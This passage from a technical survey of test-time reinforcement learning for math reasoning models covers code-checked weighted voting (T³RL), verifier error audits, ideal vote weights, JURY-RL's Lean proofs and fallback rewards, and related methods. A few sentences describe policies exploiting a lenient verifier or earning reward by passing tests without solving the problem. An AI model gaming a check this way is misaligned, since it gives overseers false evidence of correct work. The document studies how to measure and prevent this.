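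To find mistakes that repeat across problems, one can group the audited rollouts by subject, difficulty, answer form and wording such as "at most" or "distinct", then calculate the false-pass rate and recall for each group. Reading the false passes will suggest more groups, such as problems where the program counted ordered pairs instead of unordered ones. The groups quickly become too small for precise estimates. With 20 verified rollouts, a precision of 40% has a margin of error of 21 points. About one in 20 groups will also look unusual at the 5% level by chance, so a suspicious group needs to be confirmed on new problems of the same type.

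The check's reliability should also be measured separately by problem difficulty. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models judge solutions without reference answers, and found that the models recognised correct solutions less often on harder problems. According to *Checking the Checkers*, one verifier in that study rejected 49.0% of correct solutions in the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% in the easiest. With a gap like this, average recall would look good even if the verifier contributed little on the hard problems, where the majority vote is most often wrong. These models judged in words, but a model writing check programs probably has similar trouble, since it has to find a working method for each problem.

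False passes on a problem are more likely to decide the vote when they share the same wrong answer. Five verified rollouts with the same wrong answer may be enough to decide it, whereas five with different wrong answers split their support among five alternatives to the correct answer. The most direct measure is the share of problems on which some wrong answer has more verified rollouts than the correct one.

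A shuffling test checks whether passes cluster on shared wrong answers more than chance would explain. Suppose a problem has 20 wrong rollouts, 10 of which share an answer, and exactly five of the 20 pass, all with that answer. Five passes assigned at random would all land on that answer only 1.6% of the time. One problem is weak evidence, so the test should cover the whole audit. A program shuffles the verdicts among each problem's wrong rollouts about a thousand times, and after each shuffle counts the pairs of passing wrong rollouts that share an answer. If the real count exceeds nearly all the shuffled counts, the verifier passes some wrong answers more often than others, probably because its programs repeat the policy's mistakes.

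### Repeating the audit during training

An audit's results apply to the policy that produced the rollouts, and training changes that policy. In *Variation in Verification*, the models were worse at detecting strong solvers' errors than weak solvers' errors. *Checking the Checkers* reports that one verifier's false-pass rate, the share of wrong solutions it accepted, rose from 32% to 83% with stronger solvers. That comparison was between different models, and a single policy may change less during training.

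The change can be much faster when the policy can exploit the error. In Egashira and colleagues' experiment with the tolerant verifier, the false-pass rate rose to almost 100% within about 50 training steps. Their models earned a reward directly from each pass. T³RL instead rewards agreement with the weighted vote, so the policy has a less direct incentive to produce answers that pass. However, a wrong answer that passes easily can still win more votes as training goes on.

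Precision alone is a poor guide to such changes because it rises whenever the policy improves. If the share of correct rollouts in the T³RL example grew from 21% to 40% while recall and the false-pass rate stayed the same, precision would rise from 39% to 62%, even though the verifier had not improved.

The share of answers that pass also cannot replace an audit. In a run by Chen and colleagues with Qwen2.5-7B, the share of majority answers that passed the Lean check rose from 53.0% to 70.7%, while the share that were correct rose from 50.9% to 67.9%. The false-pass rate could have doubled from 17% to 34% while recall stayed at 88%, or recall could have risen to 96% while the false-pass rate stayed the same. Only a new two-by-two table can distinguish these cases.

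*Checking the Checkers* recommends reporting false passes and missed correct answers separately, with uncertainty intervals, on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training. For a long run, it makes sense to add audits in between. Each audit should use the same problems, so that differences between problems do not obscure changes in the error rates, but it needs new rollouts and check programs.

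## Weighting votes by the result of the check

T³RL's pseudo-label is the winner of a weighted vote, in which a rollout that failed its check casts one vote and a rollout that passed casts ω votes. The verification weight ω is a fixed number, which Liao and colleagues set to 5. If n rollouts end in the same answer and k of them passed, the answer scores

score = (n − k) + ωk = n + (ω − 1)k

With ω = 1, the rule is an ordinary majority vote. As ω grows, n matters less and less, until the answer with the most verified rollouts always wins.

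Anyone implementing the rule should work from the revised paper, because the formulas in the March 2026 version, taken literally, count each vote for the program's output instead of the rollout's answer. If a rollout answered 10 and its program printed 12, its vote would go to 12, and if 12 won, the rollout would earn the reward despite having answered 10. The revised pseudo-code counts the vote for the rollout's own answer, as the score above does.

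### When the extra votes change the label

Suppose a wrong answer has more rollouts than the correct one. Subtracting one score from the other shows that the correct answer wins if

(ω − 1) × (its lead in verified rollouts) > (its deficit in rollouts)

In an example with 64 rollouts, 28 give the same wrong answer, and 6 of those pass the check. Another 20 give the correct answer, and 10 of those pass. The other 16 are spread over various wrong answers, and all fail. The correct answer has 8 fewer rollouts than the leading wrong answer but 4 more verified ones. If each verified rollout counts as ω votes and each of the others as one, the correct answer wins when ω is greater than 3.

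| Answer | Rollouts | Verified | Score at ω = 2 | Score at ω = 3 | Score at ω = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 28 | 6 | 34 | 40 | 52 |
| Correct | 20 | 10 | 30 | 40 | 60 |

At ω = 3 the two answers tie. T³RL's pseudo-code then picks whichever appeared first among the rollouts, because Python's `max` function breaks ties that way.

In this example, half the correct rollouts pass, as do 21% of the rollouts with the popular wrong answer. These rates are close to the recall (51.5%) and false-pass rate (21%) of T³RL's verifier on rollouts from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, calculated from its published figures. But a verifier that repeats the policy's mistake will pass the popular wrong answer at more than its average false-pass rate. If 12 of the 28 wrong rollouts pass instead of 6, the wrong answer leads in verified rollouts as well as in total, so raising ω widens its lead, from 8 votes at ω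 = 1 to 16 at ω = 5 (76 to 60). The correct answer then loses at every value of ω, even though the verifier passes a higher share of correct rollouts (50%) than of wrong ones (43%), because the wrong answer has more rollouts and therefore gets more passes.

The average rates also determine how far the correct answer can trail in rollouts and still usually win the vote. At ω = 5, a rollout with the correct answer counts for 1 + 4 × 0.515 = 3.06 votes on average, and one with the wrong answer counts for 1 + 4 × 0.21 = 1.84. The correct answer therefore tends to win as long as the wrong one has fewer than 3.06/1.84 = 1.66 times as many rollouts. This limit is 1.25 times at ω = 2 and 1.95 times at ω = 10, and it stays below 0.515/0.21 = 2.45 times however large ω becomes.

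A more accurate check would often help more than a larger weight. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) considers an ideal scorer that doubles the weight of only the correct answers. If there are only two possible answers, the correct one then wins with just over a third of the rollouts. With the error rates of T³RL's verifier, the correct answer would need about 44% of the rollouts at ω = 2 and still 38% at ω = 5.

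Large weights are risky because a single false pass can decide the label. Suppose 40 of 64 rollouts have the correct answer, but all 40 fail the check because their programs search too large a range and run out of time. Another 23 rollouts have scattered wrong answers and also fail. The last rollout is wrong too, but its program copies the answer and passes. Under a hard filter, which discards every unverified rollout, the wrong answer wins 1–0. At ω = 5 it loses 40–5, and it would win only with ω above 40. Checks on the same problem can easily fail together for the same reason, whereas 40 independent checks with a recall of 51.5% would practically never all fail.

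### What the ideal weights would be

*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) derives the best weights for voters who err independently and whose accuracies are known, on questions with two equally likely answers. A voter who is right with probability a should get the weight log(a / (1 − a)), the logarithm of the odds of being right. If all voters are equally accurate, their weights are equal, so a plain majority vote is best. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) proves this for any number of possible answers and notes that it applies to repeated samples from the same model.

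Weighting helps only if some votes are more reliable than others. For voters slightly better than chance, *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) shows that the benefit grows with the variance of their accuracies. With 64 voters, half of them right 55% of the time and half right 65% of the time, the paper's upper bound on the probability of a wrong result is about 28% with equal weights and 20% with ideal ones.

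A rollout that passes a code check is more likely to be correct than one that fails, so its vote is more reliable. But the two-answer formula doesn't work for T³RL's verifier. Only 39% of its verified rollouts are correct, so the log-odds are negative and a pass would count against the rollout's answer. In an open-ended problem, however, 39% may be far higher than the probability of any particular wrong answer, so the useful comparison is between the correct answer and the most likely wrong one.

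Let p be the probability that a rollout gives the correct answer and q the probability that it gives the rival. If an answer is correct, a rollout ends in it and passes with probability p × recall. If the answer is the rival, the probability is q × false-pass rate. The logarithm of the ratio between these two probabilities is the weight of a verified vote, and the same reasoning gives the weight of an unverified one:

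verified vote = log(p/q) + log(recall / false-pass rate)

unverified vote = log(p/q) + log((1 − recall) / (1 − false-pass rate))

The first term in each line is the evidence from the rollout's answer, and the second is the evidence from its check. Only the ratio of the two weights affects which answer wins, so this ratio is the ideal ω. For a recall of 51.5% and a false-pass rate of 21%, natural logarithms give these values:

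| p/q | Verified vote | Unverified vote | Ideal ω |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.63 | 1.39 | 0 | no limit |
| 2 | 1.59 | 0.21 | 7.7 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 0.61 | 3.3 |
| 5 | 2.51 | 1.12 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 3.20 | 1.81 | 1.8 |

If the correct answer is ten times as common as its rival, the number of rollouts giving each answer is already strong evidence, and the check adds little. The check should count for much more when the correct answer is only twice as common. T³RL's weight of 5 is ideal when the correct answer is about 2.3 times as common.

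At p/q = 1.63, an unverified vote carries no information, and a hard filter would be the best rule. At lower ratios, a failed check is evidence against the rollout's answer, so the ideal weight is negative. T³RL cannot assign negative weights, because every rollout casts at least one vote. With a stronger verifier, negative weights would be appropriate much more often. At GPT-5-mini's recall of 79% and false-pass rate of 3%, a failed rollout should count against its answer unless the correct answer is more than about 4.7 times as common as the rival.

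These weights assume conditions that fail for false-popular answers, which are the cases the check is meant to correct. The first condition is that p/q is known. When the policy prefers the wrong answer, p/q is below 1. In the 64-rollout example it would be about 20/28, which gives a verified vote a weight of +0.56 and an unverified vote a weight of −0.82. With these values the correct answer wins by a wide margin, but using them requires knowing in advance that the majority is wrong. Wang and colleagues point out that this is generally impossible without outside supervision.

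The 21% false-pass rate is also a problem because it is an average over all wrong rollouts, and a popular mistake that the verifier shares may pass far more often. When 12 of the 28 wrong rollouts pass, the second term for a verified vote falls from 0.90 to about 0.15, so a pass is almost no evidence that the answer is correct. If the popular wrong answer passed more often than the correct one, a pass should count against it.

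With a fixed ω, the formula also gives every pass full weight, as if each were separate evidence. But the same model writes the programs for all rollouts with the same answer, working from similar reasoning each time, so six passes may all result from the same mistake.

Because p/q differs between problems and is unknown during training, a single ω is a compromise. The recall and false-pass rate can be estimated from an audit on labelled problems, and fewer labels are needed when there are several verifiers. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) presents Weaver, a system that estimates each verifier's accuracy from how often the verifiers agree, and uses a small labelled set only to estimate how many answers are correct. Weaver assumes that the verifiers' verdicts are independent among correct answers and among incorrect ones. If two coding models misread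 a problem in the same way, they would agree with each other, and Weaver would overestimate their accuracy.

### What experiments with weighted votes found

In 2023, Zhou and colleagues gave a solution a weight of 1 if GPT-4 judged it "true", 0.5 if "uncertain" and 0.2 if "false". They illustrate the rule with ten solutions to a problem about the 39th digit of 1/19 after the decimal point. Six solutions give 5, of which one is "true", one "uncertain" and four "false". Four give 2, of which three are "true" and one "uncertain". The score for 5 is 1 + 0.5 + 0.8 = 2.3, and the score for 2 is 3 + 0.5 = 3.5, so the vote picks 2, which is correct.

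In the earlier system, a "true" vote counts five times as much as a "false" one, the same ratio as in T³RL. The earlier system also has a middle category that T³RL lacks, "uncertain", whose votes count two and a half times as much as "false" ones.

With 16 solutions per problem, the weighted vote reached 84.32% on MATH, compared with 69.69% for a single solution without verification. Most of that gain came from voting itself:

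| Method | Accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|
| One solution | 69.69 |
| One solution, verified with code | 73.54 |
| Plain vote of 16 verified solutions | 83.54 |
| Weighted vote of 16 verified solutions | 84.32 |

Voting added 10 points to the accuracy of a single verified solution, and the weights contributed only 0.78. The weights helped most in intermediate algebra (1.7 points) and least in counting and probability (0.2 points). Their effect was probably small in part because GPT-4 usually revised a solution after a verdict of "false", which removed many of the errors that the weights could have corrected in the vote.

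The verdicts did help indicate which solutions were correct. When Zhou and colleagues reversed the weights, giving "false" solutions twice the weight of the others, the vote did worse than a plain majority. A vote that counted only "true" solutions beat the plain majority at every sample size from 2 to 16. This hard filter was much safer here than it would be in T³RL, because about 96% of the solutions that GPT-4 verified as "true" were correct.

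Liao and colleagues tested several values of ω by training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with each. In the March 2026 version of their paper, ω = 5 gave the best results, 20.8% on AIME 2024 and 74.6% on MATH-500, while ω = 2, ω = 10 and a hard filter all did worse. They concluded that the weight should be moderate. In the revised version, accuracy at ω = 2 is within 0.4 points of accuracy at ω = 5, and only the hard filter is clearly worse.

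The plateau is more plausible than the peak. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so with four attempts at each, 20.8% is 25 correct answers out of 120, and one more correct answer would add 0.8 points. When Liao and colleagues repeated T³RL's training on AIME, the best accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.9 points across runs. The flip condition also gives a reason to expect similar results, because moving from ω = 2 to ω = 5 changes the winner only on problems where one answer trails another in total rollouts by between one and four times its lead in verified rollouts.

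A plateau also makes the method easier to use without an answer key. Liao and colleagues compared the weights by measuring accuracy on the same benchmarks they use to report T³RL's results, which requires reference answers. Someone without those answers could not repeat the comparison, but could reasonably choose any weight from 2 to 5.

### How often the label changes

The revised version also reports the flip rate, the share of problems on which the weighted vote picks a different answer from the majority vote. It is 5.40% on AIME 2024, 10.75% on AMC and 12.87% on MATH-500. The rewards depend only on the pseudo-label, so on the other 87% to 95% of problems the same rollouts would earn the same rewards under a plain majority vote.

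Surprisingly, the label changes least often on AIME, where the majority is most often wrong and training with T³RL brings the largest gains. On very hard problems, the correct answer may have too few rollouts to win even if they all pass, and the coding model probably writes fewer programs that work. Even if every change corrected an error, changing 5.4% of the labels would lower Qwen2.5-Math-7B's initial error rate on AIME only from 63% to about 58%, so most wrong labels must remain. A corrected label can still have a lasting effect, because training makes the correct answer more common, and it may then win later votes without the check.

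The flip rate counts every changed label, whether the weighted vote replaced a wrong label with the correct one, a correct label with a wrong one, or one wrong label with another. Distinguishing these cases requires reference answers, and a small audit gives a rough estimate of their frequencies at best. With 100 labelled problems and MATH-500's flip rate, about 13 labels would change. If 9 of these changes corrected an error, 2 introduced one and 2 replaced one wrong answer with another, label accuracy would rise by 7 points. But if corrections and new errors were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 9 to 2 would still occur about 6.5% of the time.

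### Weights that need no interpreter

Some methods take the weights from the policy itself, which avoids writing and running programs. *Trust, But Verify* (2025) has a model score its own solutions as correct or incorrect, then multiplies each answer's frequency by a smoothed average of these scores. A popular answer that the model consistently judges to be wrong therefore loses most of its advantage in the vote.

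Li, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap*, measured when such self-checks improve on the majority vote. When the most common answer had a small share of the rollouts, labels chosen with the self-check were more accurate than majority labels, by over 5 percentage points at best. The advantage was almost zero at medium shares and disappeared at high ones. Their method therefore uses the self-check to choose a label only when the share is low. When the share is high, it accepts the majority answer and uses it to train the model to verify answers.

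The same idea can save compute in T³RL without changing any labels. At ω = 5, a leader with more than five times as many rollouts as the runner-up wins even if all the runner-up's rollouts pass and none of the leader's do, so there is no need to run the checks. For example, if one answer has 54 rollouts and another has 10, the closest possible weighted vote is 54 to 50. This saves no compute on problems where the vote is split, and a wrong answer with such a large majority remains the label, as it would with the checks.

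*Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Du, Huang and Li, 2026) presents DARE, a method that rewards each rollout based on how common its answer is, instead of choosing a single winner. DARE divides the number of rollouts for each answer by their average token entropy, a measure of how uncertain the policy was about each next token, and converts the results into shares that add up to 1. A rollout's basic reward is its answer's share. DARE also adds a bonus for uncommon answers that the policy gave with little uncertainty, and drops answers whose share is very small.

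The table shows how this affects the advantages that GRPO would calculate in the 64-rollout example if all answers have the same entropy, the 16 scattered answers all differ, and DARE uses only its basic reward.

| Rollouts | Majority vote | DARE's basic reward | Code-weighted vote, ω = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 with the popular wrong answer | +1.13 | +0.86 | −0.67 |
| 20 with the correct answer | −0.88 | +0.12 | +1.48 |
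| 16 with scattered wrong answers | −0.88 | −1.64 | −0.67 |

The majority vote suppresses the correct answer. DARE slightly reinforces it but reinforces the wrong answer more strongly, so only the code-weighted vote shifts the policy toward the correct answer. If the verifier made the same mistake and passed 12 of the 28 wrong rollouts, the last column would be identical to the majority vote's, and DARE would do better than both.

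With DARE's entropy weighting, the correct answer would overtake the wrong one if its rollouts had less than 20/28, or about 71%, of the entropy of the wrong answer's rollouts. But if the policy is more confident when it makes its usual mistake than when it solves the problem correctly, the weighting increases the wrong answer's lead.

DARE performed nearly as well as T³RL on the same model. Du and colleagues used DARE to train Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on AIME 2024 and reached 19.8%, compared with 15.8% for plain majority voting and 20.8% for T³RL. On AMC, DARE reached 50.2% and T³RL 50.9%. The two teams used different sampling settings and response lengths, so gaps of about a point are weak evidence of which method is better. Since DARE needs no coding model or sandbox, it is worth trying before building a code check, and including as a baseline when measuring how much the check adds.

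## Filtering answers, and what to reward when none passes

A hard filter counts only the rollouts that the verifier passed. A moderately weighted vote still counts each failed rollout once, so a popular wrong answer can beat a correct answer that the hard filter would have found.

Suppose 3 of 64 rollouts have the correct answer, 30 share one wrong answer, and the other 31 each have a different wrong answer. The table shows how many rollouts would pass on average, using the error rates calculated earlier for T³RL's 1.5-billion-parameter checker and for GPT-5-mini.

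| Verifier | Correct rollouts that pass | Popular wrong rollouts that pass | Scores at ω = 5 (correct, wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| T³RL's checker | 1.5 of 3 | 6.3 of 30 | 9, 55 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2.4 of 3 | 0.9 of 30 | 12, 34 |

With GPT-5-mini's error rates, a hard filter would pick the correct answer about 80% of the time, while the weighted vote would almost always pick the wrong one. With T³RL's checker, both rules would usually fail. The 80% figure assumes false passes are spread evenly over wrong rollouts, so it would be lower if the verifier tended to repeat the most common mistake.

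A hard filter needs a verifier that passes very few incorrect solutions. Rejecting correct solutions matters less when they are easy to replace.

### Removing candidates before ranking them

*T1* (Kang, Jeong and Cho, 2025) uses a filter to choose which answer to return, but does not train the policy on the result. It studies very small models, which are bad at checking arithmetic in words. When a one-billion-parameter Llama model verified sums of three-digit numbers, its accuracy fell steeply as the sums got longer. Writing and running code prevented most of the drop.

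T1 uses code for the calculations and a learned scorer for the rest:

1. A small model generates 64 solutions to a problem.
2. The model translates the reasoning of each solution into code, an interpreter runs it, and the model uses the output to give the solution a 1 or a 0.
3. A scorer, trained to imitate a larger model's judgements, rates each solution. T1 multiplies this rating by the 1 or 0.
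4. T1 adds up the results for solutions with the same final answer and returns the answer with the highest total.

On MATH-500, a 1B-parameter Llama model with this filter did better than an 8B one giving a single answer. A 0.5B Qwen model needed only 16 solutions to match one three times its size. Adding the filter also helped more than using a larger scorer, since a 1B scorer with the filter beat an 8B scorer without it. The code took about 611 tokens per solution, compared with 4,431 for a written verification, so it added only 14% to the tokens used for checking.

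The gains were largest in algebra, number theory and counting, and at middle difficulty levels. Accuracy fell in geometry and at the hardest level. Kang and colleagues note that the filter cannot recover a correct solution it has wrongly rejected, which probably matters most on hard problems, where few of the 64 solutions are correct.

They also prove, in a simplified setting, that rejecting more wrong answers always improves the final choice, provided the verifier still accepts as many correct answers as before. In their setting, half of all candidates are correct and the verifier scores each one 0 or 1. With two candidates, the probability of choosing a correct answer is (1 + p + q)/4, where p is the share of wrong answers that the verifier rejects and q is the share of correct answers that it accepts. A stricter check that raised p from 0.6 to 0.8 but lowered q from 0.9 to 0.7 would leave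 this probability unchanged.

If all 64 solutions fail the code check, T1's formula gives each a total of 0, so it cannot rank them. When the aim is only to return an answer, the learned scores can be used to pick one. Training also requires a rule for whether the policy should learn anything from the group.

### Filtering the steps of a solution

Strict filters are easier to justify when building a training set, because replacing a wrongly rejected solution usually takes only more compute. *rStar-Math* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies a strict filter to individual steps. The model writes each step as a sentence with a piece of Python, and the interpreter runs that code together with the code from all earlier steps. If the code does not run, the search drops the step.

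Running the code removes steps with undefined variables or malformed expressions, but a step that applies the wrong formula usually runs without an error. The method therefore uses reference answers to score the steps. A step gains a point each time a solution that includes it reaches the reference answer, and loses one each time such a solution ends in a wrong answer. For each problem, Guan and colleagues kept the two correct solutions with the highest average step scores.

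Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached 78.4% on MATH after fine-tuning on these solutions, compared with 72.4% for randomly chosen correct solutions and 73.4% for correct solutions ranked by a model that scores whole solutions. The search and the step scores also differed, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of running the code. Guan's team attributes most of the gain to the search.

After four rounds of this process, just under 10% of the 747,000 problems still had no solution that matched the answer key. The team examined 20 of them and found the key was wrong in 19. So when no solution to a problem passes, it is worth checking the problem and its key before using more compute on it.

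*GenPRM* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses code to check the labels of steps. The labels mark steps as correct or wrong, and are used to train a model to judge each step of a solution. The first labels come from sampling. A model completes the solution many times from just before the step and again from just after it, and a program counts how often it reaches the known answer. The step counts as correct if the success rate after it, divided by the rate before it, is above 0.8. If 50% of completions succeed before the step and 45% after it, the ratio is 0.9 and the step counts as correct. If only 30% succeed after it, the ratio is 0.6 and the step counts as wrong.

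A second model, QwQ-32B, then analyses each step in words, writes code to check it and judges it after seeing the output. If the two methods disagree about even one step, Zhao and colleagues discard the whole solution. This removed about 51% of the data and left 23,000 examples. A seven-billion-parameter judge trained on these examples scored 75.2 on ProcessBench, a test of finding the first error in a solution. A judge of the same size trained on about 344,000 examples scored 73.5, although the two started from different base models.

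Running code added little to this judge's accuracy when it also reasoned in words. With eight judgements per step, it scored 79.3 using words alone and 80.5 when it also wrote and ran code. Running the code helped more for a version trained to check steps with code alone, which scored 64.2 without running the code and 69.6 when running it.

### Tests inside the reward

A filter can also act on part of the reward, so that a solution with a wrong answer loses some credit instead of all of it. Liu and Xie, in a method called FSG-RL, divide each problem into smaller questions, and the policy writes a Python function for most of them. Hidden tests check what each function does. The reward for a correctly formatted solution has three parts:

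- up to 0.25 for the format and the function definitions
- up to 1.80 for code that runs, passes its tests and fits together
- 1.50 if the final answer matches the key, and 0.75 if the program's output matches the answer the policy reported

If the final answer is wrong, the second part is cut to a quarter. A solution with a wrong answer can earn at most 0.25 + 0.45 + 0.75 = 1.45, while a correct one earns at least 1.60. Without this reduction, a wrong solution could earn up to 2.80, so a policy might earn more reward by writing functions that pass their tests than by solving the problem. Keeping a quarter lets the policy learn from the solution with the best functions even when all rollouts in a group are wrong, where a final-answer reward would produce no update.

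Liu and Xie first fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B-Base on worked examples and then trained it with these rewards on 866 problems. On 400 other problems, the second stage raised final-answer accuracy from 43.25% to 67.50%. The share of complete successes, which also require every function to run and pass its hidden tests, rose from 32.25% to 52.25%. After this stage, 61 of the 270 correct answers came with a solution in which at least one function failed to run or to pass its hidden tests.

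The figures compare stages of training, so they do not show how much the tests add to an ordinary reward for correct answers. The method also needs a reference answer and a private set of tests for every problem, so it can improve the reward only when labels exist and cannot replace the vote on unlabeled problems.

### Requiring a proof of the majority answer

JURY-RL, the Lean-based method by Chen and colleagues, works without reference answers. The policy generates eight rollouts, and Lean checks only the most common answer. If the system finds a proof, the rollouts with that answer earn a reward of 1 and the others earn 0.

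JURY-RL saves compute by checking only the most common answer to each problem, but unlike T³RL, it cannot replace a wrong majority answer with a correct minority one. In a run with Qwen2.5-7B, the majority was wrong and another rollout was correct in 7.6% of groups at the start. This share peaked at 9.3% and was 5.4% after 400 steps. Checking the two or three most common answers did not improve the final accuracy. Even with one answer per problem, the proofs initially added about 200 seconds to a 100-second training step. The added time shrinks during training because the system stores its verdicts and reuses them when an answer recurs.

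Even after 400 steps, 29% of majority answers in that run had no proof. An answer without a proof can still be correct, because the system may have failed to translate the problem into Lean, especially if the problem is hard. The system produced a valid Lean statement for 97.1% of problems in miniF2F, a collection of competition problems, but for only 66.7% of those in AIME 2025.

When there is no proof, JURY-RL uses a fallback reward called ResZero, which slightly penalises the majority answer and holds a kind of vote among the remaining rollouts. Let α be the majority's share of the group and c a small constant, set to 0.01. For each rollout outside the majority, z is the share of the other minority rollouts that have the same answer, and z̄ is the average of these values. The rewards are

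majority rollout: −cα + cα²

minority rollout: α(z − z̄) + cα²

The term cα² makes the rewards in the group add up to zero. Suppose four rollouts share the majority answer, two share another, and the last two each give a different answer, so α = 0.5. Each rollout in the pair agrees with one of the three other minority rollouts, so its z is 1/3. The single answers have z = 0, so the average z̄ is 1/6. The first three rows of the table show the rewards and the advantages GRPO would calculate from them. In the last two rows, all four minority answers differ.

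| Group | Rollouts | Reward for each | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 2, 1, 1 | majority of 4 | −0.0025 | −0.04 |
| | pair | +0.086 | +1.46 |
| | two single answers | −0.081 | −1.37 |
| 4, 1, 1, 1, 1 | majority of 4 | −0.0025 | −1.00 |
| | four single answers | +0.0025 | +1.00 |

In the first group, ResZero strongly reinforces the pair and has almost no effect on the majority. In the second, the majority's reward is the same, but its advantage is about 24 times as large because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which is small when all the rewards are tiny. ResZero's effect on the majority therefore depends heavily on how the minority answers are distributed.

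This may explain why such a small penalty matters. With c = 0, the first group's advantages would barely change, but the second group would produce no update. Chen's team found that with c = 0 the policy's answers became much less varied over training, and that c = 0.1 slightly reduced accuracy.

### Comparing the fallback rewards

Chen's team trained three models with different rewards for groups without a proof. The table gives their average scores on nine benchmarks, five of them in mathematics, and also the scores for plain majority voting and training on reference answers.

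| Reward when there is no proof | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward the majority anyway | 28.26 | 30.55 | 34.16 |
| Reward a random answer | 30.14 | 27.80 | 37.03 |
| Reward nothing | 33.48 | 30.63 | 43.23 |
| ResZero | 35.40 | 31.85 | 43.90 |
| *Plain majority vote, no Lean check* | 32.64 | 30.92 | 41.42 |
| *Reference answers* | 35.56 | 31.53 | 43.90 |

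ResZero gave the best result of the four fallbacks on every model and came close to matching training on reference answers. Rewarding nothing, which leaves the group out of the update, was a good second choice and beat plain voting on both Qwen models.

Rewarding the majority answer when no proof was found did worse than plain majority voting, by 4.4 points on Qwen3-1.7B-Base and 7.3 on Qwen2.5-7B. Chen's team attributes this to the feedback loop of majority voting. That is a good reason not to reward the majority after a failed check, but it does not explain why the result was worse than plain voting. According to the published formula, this fallback gives the majority answer a reward of 1 whether or not there is a proof, so the Lean check has no effect and the rewards are identical to those of plain voting.

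The difference must come from something else, such as an implementation detail or chance variation between training runs. Both Qwen models scored 0% on AIME 2024 and 2025 with this fallback, although their scores on the much easier GSM8K were normal. Training on majority votes sometimes collapses, which may have happened in these runs but not in the plain-voting runs. On Llama, the two methods were only 0.4 points apart.

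ResZero succeeds even though the answers it promotes are usually wrong. In the run with Qwen2.5-7B, about 78% to 85% of groups with a wrong majority contained no correct rollout at all. In those groups, ResZero can only reinforce a different wrong answer. It probably helps by keeping the policy from settling on one wrong answer, so that later rollouts might still reach the right one. The policy's answers stayed more varied with ResZero than with majority voting.

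### Withholding labels when the vote is close

Even without a verifier, the training program can leave a problem unlabeled when the vote is close. In *What If Consensus Lies?*, Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026) accept the most common answer as the pseudo-label only if it has at least 37.5% of the rollouts and leads the runner-up by more than 12.5 percentage points. With 64 rollouts, that answer needs at least 24 votes and a lead of at least 9.

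The method also uses negative labels, which mark answers that training should make less likely. An answer gets a negative label if fewer than 12.5% of the rollouts reach it and the policy was at least as uncertain while producing it as it was on average for that problem. The uncertainty condition is meant to protect rare correct answers.

In the earlier example, 28 of 64 rollouts share a wrong answer, 20 are correct and 16 have scattered wrong answers. The shared wrong answer leads by exactly 8, so no answer becomes the pseudo-label. If all the scattered answers get negative labels, those rollouts have an advantage of −1.73 and all others have +0.58, ignoring a small adjustment for uncertainty. Training then reinforces the correct answer, which a majority vote would have suppressed, but it reinforces the shared wrong answer just as much. If one more rollout had that wrong answer, it would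 become the pseudo-label.

The method helped most on hard problems. With 32 rollouts per question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached 26.9% on AIME 2025, compared with 16.8% for TTRL, while the two were practically equal on MATH-500. For the smaller Qwen2.5-3B, Yan and colleagues also tested the parts separately:

| Training of Qwen2.5-3B | AIME 2025 | AMC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.9 | 23.2 |
| TTRL | 2.6 | 39.4 |
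| Full method | 8.4 | 41.5 |
| Without the thresholds for positive labels | 3.9 | 41.8 |
| Without negative labels | 1.2 | 37.7 |

When the method withheld positive labels but assigned no negative ones, the model ended up no better on AIME than before training, presumably because few problems produced a useful update. The thresholds can also be too strict. On Minerva, a set of science problems, the full method scored 29.5%, below TTRL's 31.6%. Yan's team suggests that the small model's answers were too scattered to meet the thresholds, partly because equivalent answers written differently were counted as separate.

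If eight rollouts give four different answers, with counts of 4, 2, 1 and 1, Yan's rule rewards the most common answer, whereas JURY-RL penalises it if Lean finds no proof. A policy that makes the same mistake in half its rollouts would therefore learn to repeat that mistake under Yan's rule.

### Applying these rules to Python checks

When no rollout passes in T³RL, each rollout gets one vote and the majority answer becomes the label, so the policy learns from an answer the verifier has not confirmed. All the rollouts in a group should rarely fail by chance. If the verifier passed each of 64 rollouts independently with a probability of only 20%, it would reject all of them in fewer than one in a million groups. A group without a pass therefore suggests a common cause, such as a problem that the coding model cannot turn into a working program.

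What to reward when no answer passes depends on why the checks failed. If the programs crashed or ran out of time, and new programs do too, there is no evidence against the answers. Giving all rollouts the same reward then removes the group from the update.

A program that runs and prints a different answer is evidence against the majority answer, but much weaker evidence than a missing proof in JURY-RL. At the start of JURY-RL's Qwen2.5-7B run, 51% of majority answers were correct and 47% had no proof. Given the Lean pipeline's recall of 88%, about 13% of the answers without a proof must have been correct. If T³RL's checker tested the same answers once each, about 39% of those that failed would be correct. Penalising them as ResZero does would often suppress a correct answer, so it is safer to leave the group out. With GPT-5-mini's error rates, about 18% of the failed answers would be correct,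 and a penalty would be easier to justify.

Positive rewards also need more care with Python, because a program can copy the answer or repeat the solution's mistake. Even so, checking only the majority answer, as JURY-RL does, could improve the labels considerably. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's majority answer was correct on 37% of AIME 2024 problems. If a checker with T³RL's average error rates tested each majority answer once, about 32% of the answers would pass, and 59% of those would be correct. The 59% would be lower if common mistakes pass more often than other wrong answers. The policy would also train on fewer problems, mostly easier ones, because answers to hard problems are the least likely to pass.

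## Training on checked labels

T³RL changes only the rule that chooses the pseudo-label in TTRL's training loop, so any difference in final accuracy between the two methods should come from the labels or from chance variation between runs.

### One update, step by step

For each question, Liao and colleagues proceed as follows.

1. The policy generates 64 rollouts of up to 2,560 tokens each, and a program extracts their final answers.
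2. For every rollout, a checking model writes a Python program of up to 1,024 tokens. The usual checker is a 1.5-billion-parameter model specialised in code.
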